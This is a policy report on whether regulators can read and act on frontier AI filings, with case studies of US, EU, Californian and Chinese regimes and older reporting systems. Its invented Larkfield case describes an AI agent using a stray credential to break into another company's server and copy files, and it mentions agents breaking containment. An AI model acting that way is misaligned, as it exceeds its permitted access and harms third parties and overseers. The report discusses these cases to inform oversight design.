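# Whether government agencies can read and act on frontier AI disclosures

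## What an agency needs in order to use an AI filing

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define such models by the amount of computation used to train them. Since 2022, several governments have required, or tried to require, their developers to send information to a public body. A filing is a document that a developer sends under a legal duty or a formal request, such as a registration, a set of survey answers, a summary of a risk assessment or an incident report. The body that receives it is the recipient. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was an early recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department followed, then the AI Office of the European Commission, and then California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly handles disasters such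 as wildfires and earthquakes.

Governments ask for filings because developers know far more about their models than officials do. A developer can follow a model through training, run it without its safeguards and read the logs. An official without a filing sees only the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish. The US think tank CNAS (2025) described technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns of an extreme case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists.

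Officials want the information for different purposes. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wanted to know whether models were reliable and secure enough for defence suppliers to build into their products, and what hostile actors might do with them. It therefore asked for the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication. California's legislature judged, in the findings attached to its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, that some developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent and too thin to protect the public (reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement behind that law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence,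 and government bodies check it.

### From filing to decision

An agency takes seven steps to make full use of a filing: receipt, logging, triage (sorting by urgency and importance), technical analysis, follow-up questions, a decision, and referral to another body. A filing can stop at any of these steps.

In an invented case under California's rules, a developer called Larkfield is testing an unreleased model as a software agent. Overnight the agent finds a login token that an engineer left in a configuration file, uses it to enter another company's server, copies some files there and keeps running for six hours. An engineer notices and shuts it down, and nobody is hurt.

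Larkfield may never send the report. Its lawyers first have to decide whether the escape is a "critical safety incident", the state's legal term for the serious events that a developer must report, and they could well decide that it isn't. When OpenAI agents broke containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state took the position that the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, according to the statutory text on the legal site Counsel Stack. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate for that kind of incident, which may be a police force.

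Suppose Larkfield files its report on day eleven. The statute requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A clerk can log that in a minute, but connecting the report to related documents is harder. Larkfield's last quarterly risk summary may describe the same model under a code name, and an amended report may arrive three weeks later with the server owner's account. If nobody links the three documents, the analyst works from the least detailed one.

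The agency then has to triage the filing, and Larkfield's own wording can lead an officer to rank it too low. An officer who ranks emergencies by casualties would read "contained, no injuries" and put it near the bottom. An AI specialist might put it near the top, because the agent found and used a credential that nobody had given it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Part of the answer depends on what the law makes reportable. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warned that overly inclusive criteria can bury important reports among unimportant ones, and advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, then revising it as reports come in. The Hugging Face case suggests that a narrow definition reduces the number of reports partly by excluding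 events that a specialist would want to see.

If a specialist does get the report, they must work out whether the model looked for a way out or followed a vague instruction and used access that an engineer had left open. They must also judge whether Larkfield's released models would do the same. A one-page report cannot settle either question. The specialist needs the agent's logs, its instructions, earlier test results and perhaps access to the model, along with enough experience of such systems to interpret them. An agency without such a specialist can do little more than repeat the developer's account.

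The analyst asks Larkfield for the logs, and Larkfield declines. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but the law's provisions on the office don't empower it to demand an answer. In the European Union, the same request could come with a threat of fines.

Suppose Larkfield cooperates after all, and the logs show the model searching for credentials unprompted. The sensible decision might be to make the company isolate its tests properly. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system in which the agency that receives notice of an incident also helps amend the developer's security and safety procedures. SB 53 gives Cal OES no such role, so the office can only close the file or pass it on.

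Cal OES or the Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but does not have to, and must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The permitted recipients include no foreign authority, which would matter if the server were in Germany. The Attorney General also enforces the law's civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation*, 2025), but a penalty for breaking the reporting rules would not fix Larkfield's test environment. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling.

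### Technical staff, secure handling and a mandate to act

Most of these failures occur because an agency lacks one or more of three things, each of which is much less useful without the others. It needs technical staff who can judge claims about training, testing, security and model behaviour. It needs secure handling, with rules and systems that govern who may see a filing, where the agency stores it and with whom it may share it. It also needs a legal mandate to ask questions, test a model, order a change, impose a penalty or refer the matter to a body with those powers.

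The EU AI Office at first had some experts but no powers of compulsion. Until 2 August 2026, it could engage with developers only informally (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its staff could read a document, notice a gap and ask about it, but the developer could ignore the question without risking a fine. Since that date, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

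Under European privacy law, by contrast, national data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its turnover, but Christoph notes that critics have faulted some of them for thin resources and inconsistent enforcement. An AI regulator in that position could order Larkfield to hand over its logs but have nobody to read them.

An agency with both experts and powers also needs a secure place to keep the documents. BIS, for example, asked for red-team results and a description of the physical and digital protections around model weights, the numerical parameters that would give a thief the model itself. Such a file would be very valuable to spies. If the agency kept it on an ordinary shared drive, developers' lawyers would cut each answer to the legal minimum, and prudent officials would hesitate to ask for more. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give government sensitive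 commercial information at little risk, but they assume the government can vouch for its information security. Access rules can also be too strict. SB 53 restricts reports on internal model use to personnel with a specific need to know, which is reasonable but could leave a filing unread if the only person able to understand it works for another department.

A serious argument against giving the recipient too much power is that people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability. American aviation handles this by separating the roles. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, which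 does. The argument is strongest for voluntary reports, since a legal duty to file makes it harder to stay silent. A mandate is still needed, because the argument concerns only which body should hold it. A recipient without powers can be useful if it is able and willing to call on a body that has them.

### Signs that someone read a filing

Wei and Heim list four things a recipient can do with a report: share the information, disclose it, audit the developer or take regulatory action. Each action leaves evidence, some of it better than the rest.

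A specific follow-up question is good evidence that an agency has read a filing, because a person has to read a document to know what is missing from it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October 2026 Euronews report that the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, so someone had evidently read those documents. A standard questionnaire sent to every company would be much weaker evidence, and an automatic receipt would be no evidence at all. A test of the model is stronger evidence than a question if it targets a weakness that the filing described. A referral usually means that someone thought another body should see the contents, although a clerk can forward a report without opening it. A published finding proves that the agency read the filing if it uses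 details that only the filing contained.

It is harder to tell whether a rule change resulted from filings. In November 2026, California's government recommended wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, but officials could have learned of the best-known ones from newspapers rather than from filings.

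Outsiders often cannot see what an agency does with a filing. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and BIS treats survey answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which authorises it to collect them. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly report, but the report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents it has reviewed, so the backlog of unreviewed filings need not appear. Other signs reach a small audience. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office described its enforcement work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a Larkfield report that an expert read and dismissed from one that nobody opened, so public silence is weak evidence of neglect and no evidence of diligence.

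### Scheduled, triggered and demanded information

The demands on an agency also depend on what prompts a filing, and some filings arrive on a schedule. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal model use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. BIS also planned quarterly reports, and a company that had dropped below the reporting criteria would still have had to file seven in a row confirming that nothing had changed. Routine filings like these are easy to skim, but they may be useful later. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that a written record helps regulators confront a developer whose safety claims turn out to be incomplete or misleading.

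Developers submit other filings, such as Larkfield's, in response to an event. These are more urgent and usually more informative, but they depend on the developer noticing the event and classifying it as reportable.

The agency can also demand information. BIS did so with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials choose what to ask about, so the quality of a demand depends on how much they already know. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that an agency must know whom to ask before it can use this power, and it may not know that when a model is used only inside the company that developed it. Scheduled and triggered filings can give the agency a first indication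 of whom to ask.

The four recipients differ in which of these they receive and what they can do about a poor answer. China's row includes illegal-content reports under the August 2023 generative AI rules that Wei and Heim describe. The quarterly reports to BIS remained a plan, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed. California's duties began on 1 January 2026, the effective date given in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

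| Recipient | Type of body | What it receives | Since | Can it compel answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National internet regulator | Algorithm and AI service registrations; reports of illegal content | 2022 for the registry; August 2023 for generative AI | Yes; providers must cooperate with inspections |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Export-control and industrial-survey agency in the Commerce Department | Answers to a mandatory survey; quarterly reports proposed but not made final | January 2024 | Yes, under the Defense Production Act, though President Trump rescinded the order behind the AI survey in January 2025 |
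| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Technical documentation, model reports and answers to requests for information | August 2025, when developers' duties began | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | State emergency-management agency | Critical safety incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | January 2026 | No such power in SB 53; the Attorney General enforces penalties |

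## How filings went unread in earlier reporting systems

US agencies were collecting reports they could not use long before any government asked for AI filings. Auditors and an inspector general later examined three of these systems, and each had failed for a different reason. Banks send the US Treasury far more reports than its staff could read. The Department of Homeland Security required chemical plants to write security plans, then took years to review them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked into detailed complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff, but it assigned the work to people who did not understand the evidence.

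### Bank reports and excess volume

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report when it judges that a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that stores them in a database that police forces and other agencies can search.

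FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives totals of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports. At one hour per report and 120 reading hours a month per analyst, FinCEN would need about 3,300 analysts to read the suspicious activity reports alone. It relies on searching instead. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches of the data that year, and FinCEN supplied about 540 analytical reports of its own.

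The best count of how many reports anyone opens covers cash reports and comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) compared the 167 million cash reports that banks and other businesses filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023 with the access records of FinCEN's search portal. Law enforcement had accessed about 5.4% of them through the portal. Some agencies download the data into their own systems, so GAO also combined the portal's records with those agencies' logs for 2023. In that year, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports through the portal or their own systems.

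These figures are only a rough guide to how many reports were read. The internal system used by the tax service's criminal investigators logs an access whenever a loaded page happens to include a report, and a portal user can download 5,000 reports in one batch without looking at any of them. But an investigator can also read a report's main details in a list of search results without leaving a record.

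The use of suspicious activity reports is harder to track because law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on it, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022). The partial numbers suggest heavier use. According to GAO's 2024 audit, banks and other filers reported more than 900,000 instances a year of "structuring", in which a customer splits up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 line. Agencies opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. These two figures do not give the share of reports that were read, because an agency may open the same report twice or go back to an old one.

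Part of the excess came from the $10,000 reporting threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972 and never adjusted for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

### How penalties can make reports less informative

The dollar amount of a transfer alone never obliges a bank to file a suspicious activity report, so the number of reports depends partly on how much banks fear a fine. The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled how that fear affects the information the government gets. In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transfer and sees a high or low signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank then decides whether to pay to file a report. The report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects laundering, so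 the government learns only whether the bank filed one. The government puts different amounts of effort into investigating reported and unreported transfers. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 out of 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The bank sees a high signal on 80 of the laundering transfers and 180 of the 900 honest ones. If it reports only those 260, 31% of the reports concern laundering, compared with under 3% of the unreported transfers, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports all 1,000, 10% of the reports concern laundering, the same rate as among all transfers, so the fact that a transfer was reported doesn't help investigators decide where to look.

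The size of the fine determines which of these happens. When the signal is low, the bank compares the cost of filing, *c*, with the fine it can expect for staying silent. The expected fine is the chance that the transfer is laundering after all, *β*, times the chance that the government finds out, *I*, times the fine itself, *F*. The bank therefore files on an apparently innocent transfer when

*F* > *c* / (*βI*)

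With a filing cost of $50, a *β* of 2.7% and an *I* of 5%, any fine above $37,000 makes the bank report everything. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, a fine below $5,750 makes it cheaper for the bank not to monitor at all. Only a fine between $5,750 and $37,000 produces informative reports.

In the model, prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first, then fall back to their level with no fines. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue falls once rates are too high. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks spend money producing useless reports. The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because the government investigates those crimes harder and is already more likely to catch a bank that fails to report.

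Takáts found US data consistent with this mechanism. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of suspicion reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is weak because prosecutions also depend on which cases prosecutors choose to pursue, and many prosecutors' priorities changed after September 2001.

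Evidence from Italy, by contrast, indicates that pressure on filers can produce better information. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential supervisory data to estimate how on-site inspections changed what banks filed. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. One possible reason is that an inspector looks at how a bank reached its judgements, whereas the government in Takáts's model can never check what the bank saw.

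Takáts proposed lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would charge banks for some of the extra work that each unnecessary report creates for whoever has to find the important ones.

### Chemical plants and the review queue

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. The resulting rules required a plant to report its stocks if it held at least a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals. The department sorted the high-risk plants into four tiers and required each plant to submit a security plan. Inspectors could not check whether a plant was following its plan until the department had approved it, so an unread plan delayed every later step.

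By November 2011, more than four years after the rules came out, the responsible division had not approved a single plan. An internal memorandum by its director, leaked to the press a month later, cited a failure to hire people with the right skills and an overly complicated review process. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) reports that reviewers had no guidance on judging a plan as a whole, so they treated 18 broad performance standards as a checklist. It also describes an interim procedure that then passed each plan from one specialist to the next, for example from physical security to chemicals to computer security, and sent thousands of plans to a single quality reviewer. The department had devoted about $442 million to the programme from 2007 to 2012 and had authority for 242 full-time positions in 2012.

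In July 2012 the division began having teams of specialists review each plan together. The teams returned a deficient plan as soon as they found a problem, whereas earlier reviewers had finished the whole review first. They also let inspectors visit a plant while some questions were still open. The division had approved 18 plans by December and expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. About 3,120 plans still awaited a first review, and GAO estimated that reviewing them would take another seven to nine years. That estimate excluded about 900 plants that the department had not yet assigned to a final tier.

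Approvals did speed up. By May 2014 the department had approved 719 plans, or about 18% of regulated facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2014). It had averaged just over 40 a month since the end of 2012, between the 30 to 40 that officials had expected and the 50 they thought possible by mid-2013. The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015) interpreted GAO's next audit to mean that the department had generally corrected the earlier problems. But by then the auditors had found a different one, that the department was not dealing with errors in some of the data that plants reported. GAO told it to verify one of the figures it used to judge risk, the distance over which a toxic release could do harm.

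GAO made its estimate for the chemical plants by simple division, and similar arithmetic works for any agency that receives filings. Suppose *a* filings arrive each month, each takes *h* hours to review, and *n* analysts each work *p* hours a month. The agency can review *np/h* filings a month. If more than that arrive, its backlog grows by *a* − *np/h* each month.

A hypothetical agency receives 40 filings a month, each needing 30 hours to read, and has six analysts with 120 hours a month each. Their 720 hours are enough to read 24 filings, so 16 join the backlog every month. After a year, 192 filings are waiting, which is eight months' work. If the agency reads filings in order of arrival, it would get to a new one eight months after it arrived.

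Hiring four more analysts would stop the backlog growing but never clear it, because ten people can read exactly the 40 filings that come in each month. Clearing it within a year would take 14 analysts. Triage would cost less than hiring. If analysts looked only quickly at routine filings and the average review fell to 15 hours, the original six could read 48 filings a month and clear the backlog in two years. But someone would have to decide which filings are routine, and might be wrong.

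The formula treats analysts as interchangeable and review as a single step. When review has several steps, the slowest one limits how quickly filings are finished. More chemists would not have sped up the interim procedure at Homeland Security, because their finished work would have piled up waiting for the quality reviewer.

### The Madoff complaints

In the Madoff case, SEC staff opened the complaints, assigned them and worked on them, sometimes for months, with no comparable queue. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and confessed in December 2008. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints since 1992. One of them arrived in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and the 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme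 "highly likely". The complaints cited returns that were too steady to be real and more options trading than seemed possible.

The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations, but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was trading. Kotz's outside experts called such confirmation the most critical step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme. In 1992, examiners sought records from the central depository that tracks share ownership, but got them through Madoff. In one examination in the mid-2000s, the team drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that it had no activity in his account for the period in question. The assistant director in charge did not follow up, and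 the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

Kotz described the examination teams and the later enforcement staff as relatively inexperienced. The examiners concentrated on front-running, or trading ahead of a client's order. The enforcement staff spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether investors had received adequate disclosures. They caught him in lies but accepted his explanations. Several private firms, which had no power to compel answers, looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

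That comparison is the best evidence that the SEC lacked skill more than information or legal authority. Inexperience explains only part of the failure. Somebody on the team knew enough to draft the letter to the dealers' association but lacked the time or the backing to send it. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other until Madoff mentioned it to one of them. Kotz found no evidence that senior officials had interfered. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby doubted that more money would solve the problem, because he thought the SEC was failing to use what it already had.

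One change Kotz was considering would require someone experienced in a complaint's subject to review it before staff could drop it. Another would require the agency to record why it did or did not act on each complaint, and who decided.

The complaints to the SEC came from outsiders who said plainly what they thought was wrong. Agencies that receive AI disclosures will often lack that advantage, because a developer has little reason to be so blunt about its own model. Their staff may therefore need more expertise than the SEC's staff would have needed.

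### Few filers and scarce skill

Few companies build frontier models, so agencies that receive AI disclosures are unlikely to face anything like the millions of reports that banks file. If ten developers each filed four risk summaries and two incident reports a year, an agency would receive five filings a month. At 30 hours per filing, reviewing them would take 150 hours a month, which two analysts could easily handle.

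The calculation changes if *n* counts only people who can judge a report's contents. An experienced emergency planner could log the hypothetical Larkfield report and phone the company, but could not interpret the agent's logs. An agency with fifty such planners and no AI specialist would have zero capacity to interpret those logs.

A proper review might also take 300 hours per filing instead of 30 if it means going through logs, repeating some of the developer's tests and questioning its engineers. The same five filings would then require 13 specialists. An agency with only two would probably shorten its reviews to what they could finish, much as the SEC's examiners decided not to ask for data that would take too long to read.

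Speed also matters more. The backlog formula uses monthly averages, so an agency with no backlog can still be too slow. One analyst with 120 hours a month needs about a week for a 30-hour review. That is fast enough for a quarterly summary, but not for a report that a model is still running on someone else's computers. For such reports the agency needs a specialist on call, but that person may have nothing urgent to do for most of the year, so the position will look like an obvious budget cut.

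A shortage of skill is also harder for outsiders to see. GAO could estimate how long the backlog of chemical security plans would take to clear by dividing the number of unreviewed plans by the monthly review rate. A similar count would not have exposed the SEC's problem, because its staff had opened the Madoff cases and closed most of them. An agency receiving AI disclosures could likewise report that it had reviewed every filing on time, even if it understood very few of them.

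The over-reporting Takáts describes could take a different form in AI filings. Ten developers worried about penalties would file few reports, but they could write very long ones that list every conceivable risk and make none stand out. Officials dealing with ten companies can call each one and ask which risk worries it most, which an agency with 335,000 filers cannot do. Takáts's model assumes that a filer cannot convey how suspicious it is, but a call gets around this if the official can judge the answer. A large increase in reportable incidents, or in the number of companies that must file, would bring back the problem of volume.

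### Whether an unread filing still has value

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that a filing does some good even if nobody reads it when it arrives. It may help a later investigator, expose the company to liability for false statements, or make the company think harder while writing it.

The bank reports are strong evidence that old filings help investigators, even though most reports in such an archive will never matter and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports are losing value, and points out that only 11.7% of the tax service's criminal investigations began with one. But FinCEN also reports that the database held at least one filing on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases those investigators opened in fiscal 2025, and that they searched the data in 94% of their cases. GAO estimated from its 2024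 survey that 96% of agencies with direct access to the database had used cash reports in the previous three years, often by searching for a suspect's name.

The figures somewhat overstate the benefit. A restaurant owner who banks a lot of cash will have reports on file whether or not they help to prove tax fraud. GAO also estimated that 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of the cash reports, and that 64% would have worked about as efficiently if they had. Reporting also costs banks money. When GAO examined the costs of 11 banks in 2018, reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28% of what they spent on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act.

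Searching by name would be less useful in an archive of AI filings, which would cover ten well-known developers, than in bank records, where a suspect could be any of millions of customers. An old risk summary becomes valuable when someone compares it with the company's logs from six months later, which again takes a specialist. The comparison may also come too late. A fraud investigator can sometimes recover stolen money years afterwards, but an agency that goes back to the files after a dangerous model has escaped can only establish who knew what.

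Liability for false statements also depends on someone reading them, though not necessarily right away. A company that expects somebody to check its claims eventually, perhaps in a lawsuit, has a reason to be accurate now. Madoff gave SEC staff false and contradictory answers for years, including in testimony. The staff noticed some of the contradictions but let them pass, so he had little reason to fear further questions.

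It is plausible that writing a filing makes a company more careful, but this idea has the least evidence behind it. A plant manager who has to describe the perimeter fence, for example, may well notice a hole in it. GAO's audits of the chemical programme did not measure this effect, but they found errors in plants' data, which suggests that a duty to report did not by itself make every plant careful. The Italian study suggests the same, because banks already required to report filed more after an inspector visited.

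A filing that officials receive but do not understand can also do harm. Kotz found that the SEC's failed examinations had lent Madoff credibility. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had already examined his business, and some were reassured that it had found no fraud.

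## China's internet regulator and its AI registry, 2022 to 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acts on the AI filings it receives. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, officials or their contractors question the model themselves, and they can delay the launch until its answers satisfy them. Most of this work concerns what a model tells the public, especially about politics. The filings contain little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

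### From news feeds to chatbots

The CAC began regulating AI through its control of online content. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows the first rules back to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms chose each reader's stories and so weakened the Communist Party's ability to set a single narrative. The CAC drafted rules on recommendation algorithms, which three other government bodies also signed and which took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules never mention artificial intelligence, but they created the algorithm registry. A company whose algorithm could affect public opinion or had "social mobilization capabilities" had to describe the algorithm to the CAC and assess its security.

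Rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made text, images, audio and video) followed in January 2023. They extended registration to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's product. According to Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Baidu therefore registered its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

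In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI. The measures mostly repeat the earlier duties to assess security and register, but in practice the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure alongside the old one. Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers about it between April and June 2024, and one said that the practice had come first and formal law might follow later.

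### Registration, filing and the lighter route

A company may now face three procedures with confusingly similar names. The original one is algorithm registration. Under the 2022 rules, a company had to complete it within ten working days after starting a service, so officials were not meant to approve anything in advance. The company submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. Bit Wise's sources described registration as largely a formality.

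The generative AI filing applies to models that a company offers to the public and involves tests before launch. In *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners explain that a company with a generative product must both register its algorithm with the central CAC and make the generative AI filing with the provincial office.

Application registration is the lighter route, for a product that calls a model already on file. A travel company that used DeepSeek's model to run its help page would take this route. Local offices handle these cases, according to the latest notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A product already online must display the name of the model it uses and either the model's filing number or its own registration number.

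### One filing from start to finish

A hypothetical Shanghai company, Lanhe, wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model. It first completes the algorithm registration, then either applies to the Shanghai cyberspace office for a generative AI filing or waits for the authorities to ask for one. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who starts the filing process.

Lanhe's package includes a security self-assessment report, its user agreement, the rules staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the questions Lanhe used to test the model.

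Lanhe also creates test accounts for the Shanghai office, which testers use to question the unreleased chatbot. The CAC does not publish what they ask, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the priority. If the chatbot says something unacceptable about a political subject, Lanhe has to retrain it and let the testers try again, which can take several rounds. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit, but it may have to keep doing so for a long time.

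Sources gave Bit Wise different accounts of what happens between Shanghai and Beijing. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, and others said that they only forward documents to the central CAC. Practice may vary by province. When the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to a public list. Officials seem to stay in contact with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

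Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan concluded that officials ran the process more like a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews fit Sheehan's account better for public chatbots. Zhang's description is closer to the original algorithm registration.

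The power to withhold acceptance gives officials an unusually direct way to get their questions answered, which California's emergency office lacks. If Lanhe ignores a question from the Shanghai office, its chatbot stays off the market.

### The content test

A national standard sets out how Lanhe should test its own model. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

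The company builds three sets of questions and draws samples from them:

| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 checked by hand | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 checked by hand | Model refuses no more than 5% |

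The last set prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political. It must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company must update its questions at least monthly and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it must update weekly. It must also sample each source of training data, and it may not train on a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy".

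A chatbot can meet the standard's overall pass marks while failing completely on one subject. The main set needs only 50 questions on terrorism, so a chatbot that answered all 50 badly and everything else well would fail just 2.5% of a 2,000-question set and pass easily. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because it needs only 20 questions on terrorism, which is 4% of a 500-question set, and the model is allowed to get 5% wrong. A tester with an account might still notice it.

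CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### How many filings the CAC completes

The registry had 64 completed filings by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024 (Cui, *China Daily*, 2025). Another 446 brought the total to 748 by December 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The registry added 48 more in January and February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 in March and April (Digital Policy Alert's next entry).

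The pace of filings then increased. The financial news outlet 第一财经 reported 120 filings for May and June in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 124 for July and August in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC's notice for September and October adds 133 filings. In the table, the totals for February and April 2026 are sums of the published figures.

| End of | Filings added since previous row | Total filings | Total application registrations |
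|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Registrations through the lighter route grew faster, from 46 in January and February 2026 to 224 in September and October.

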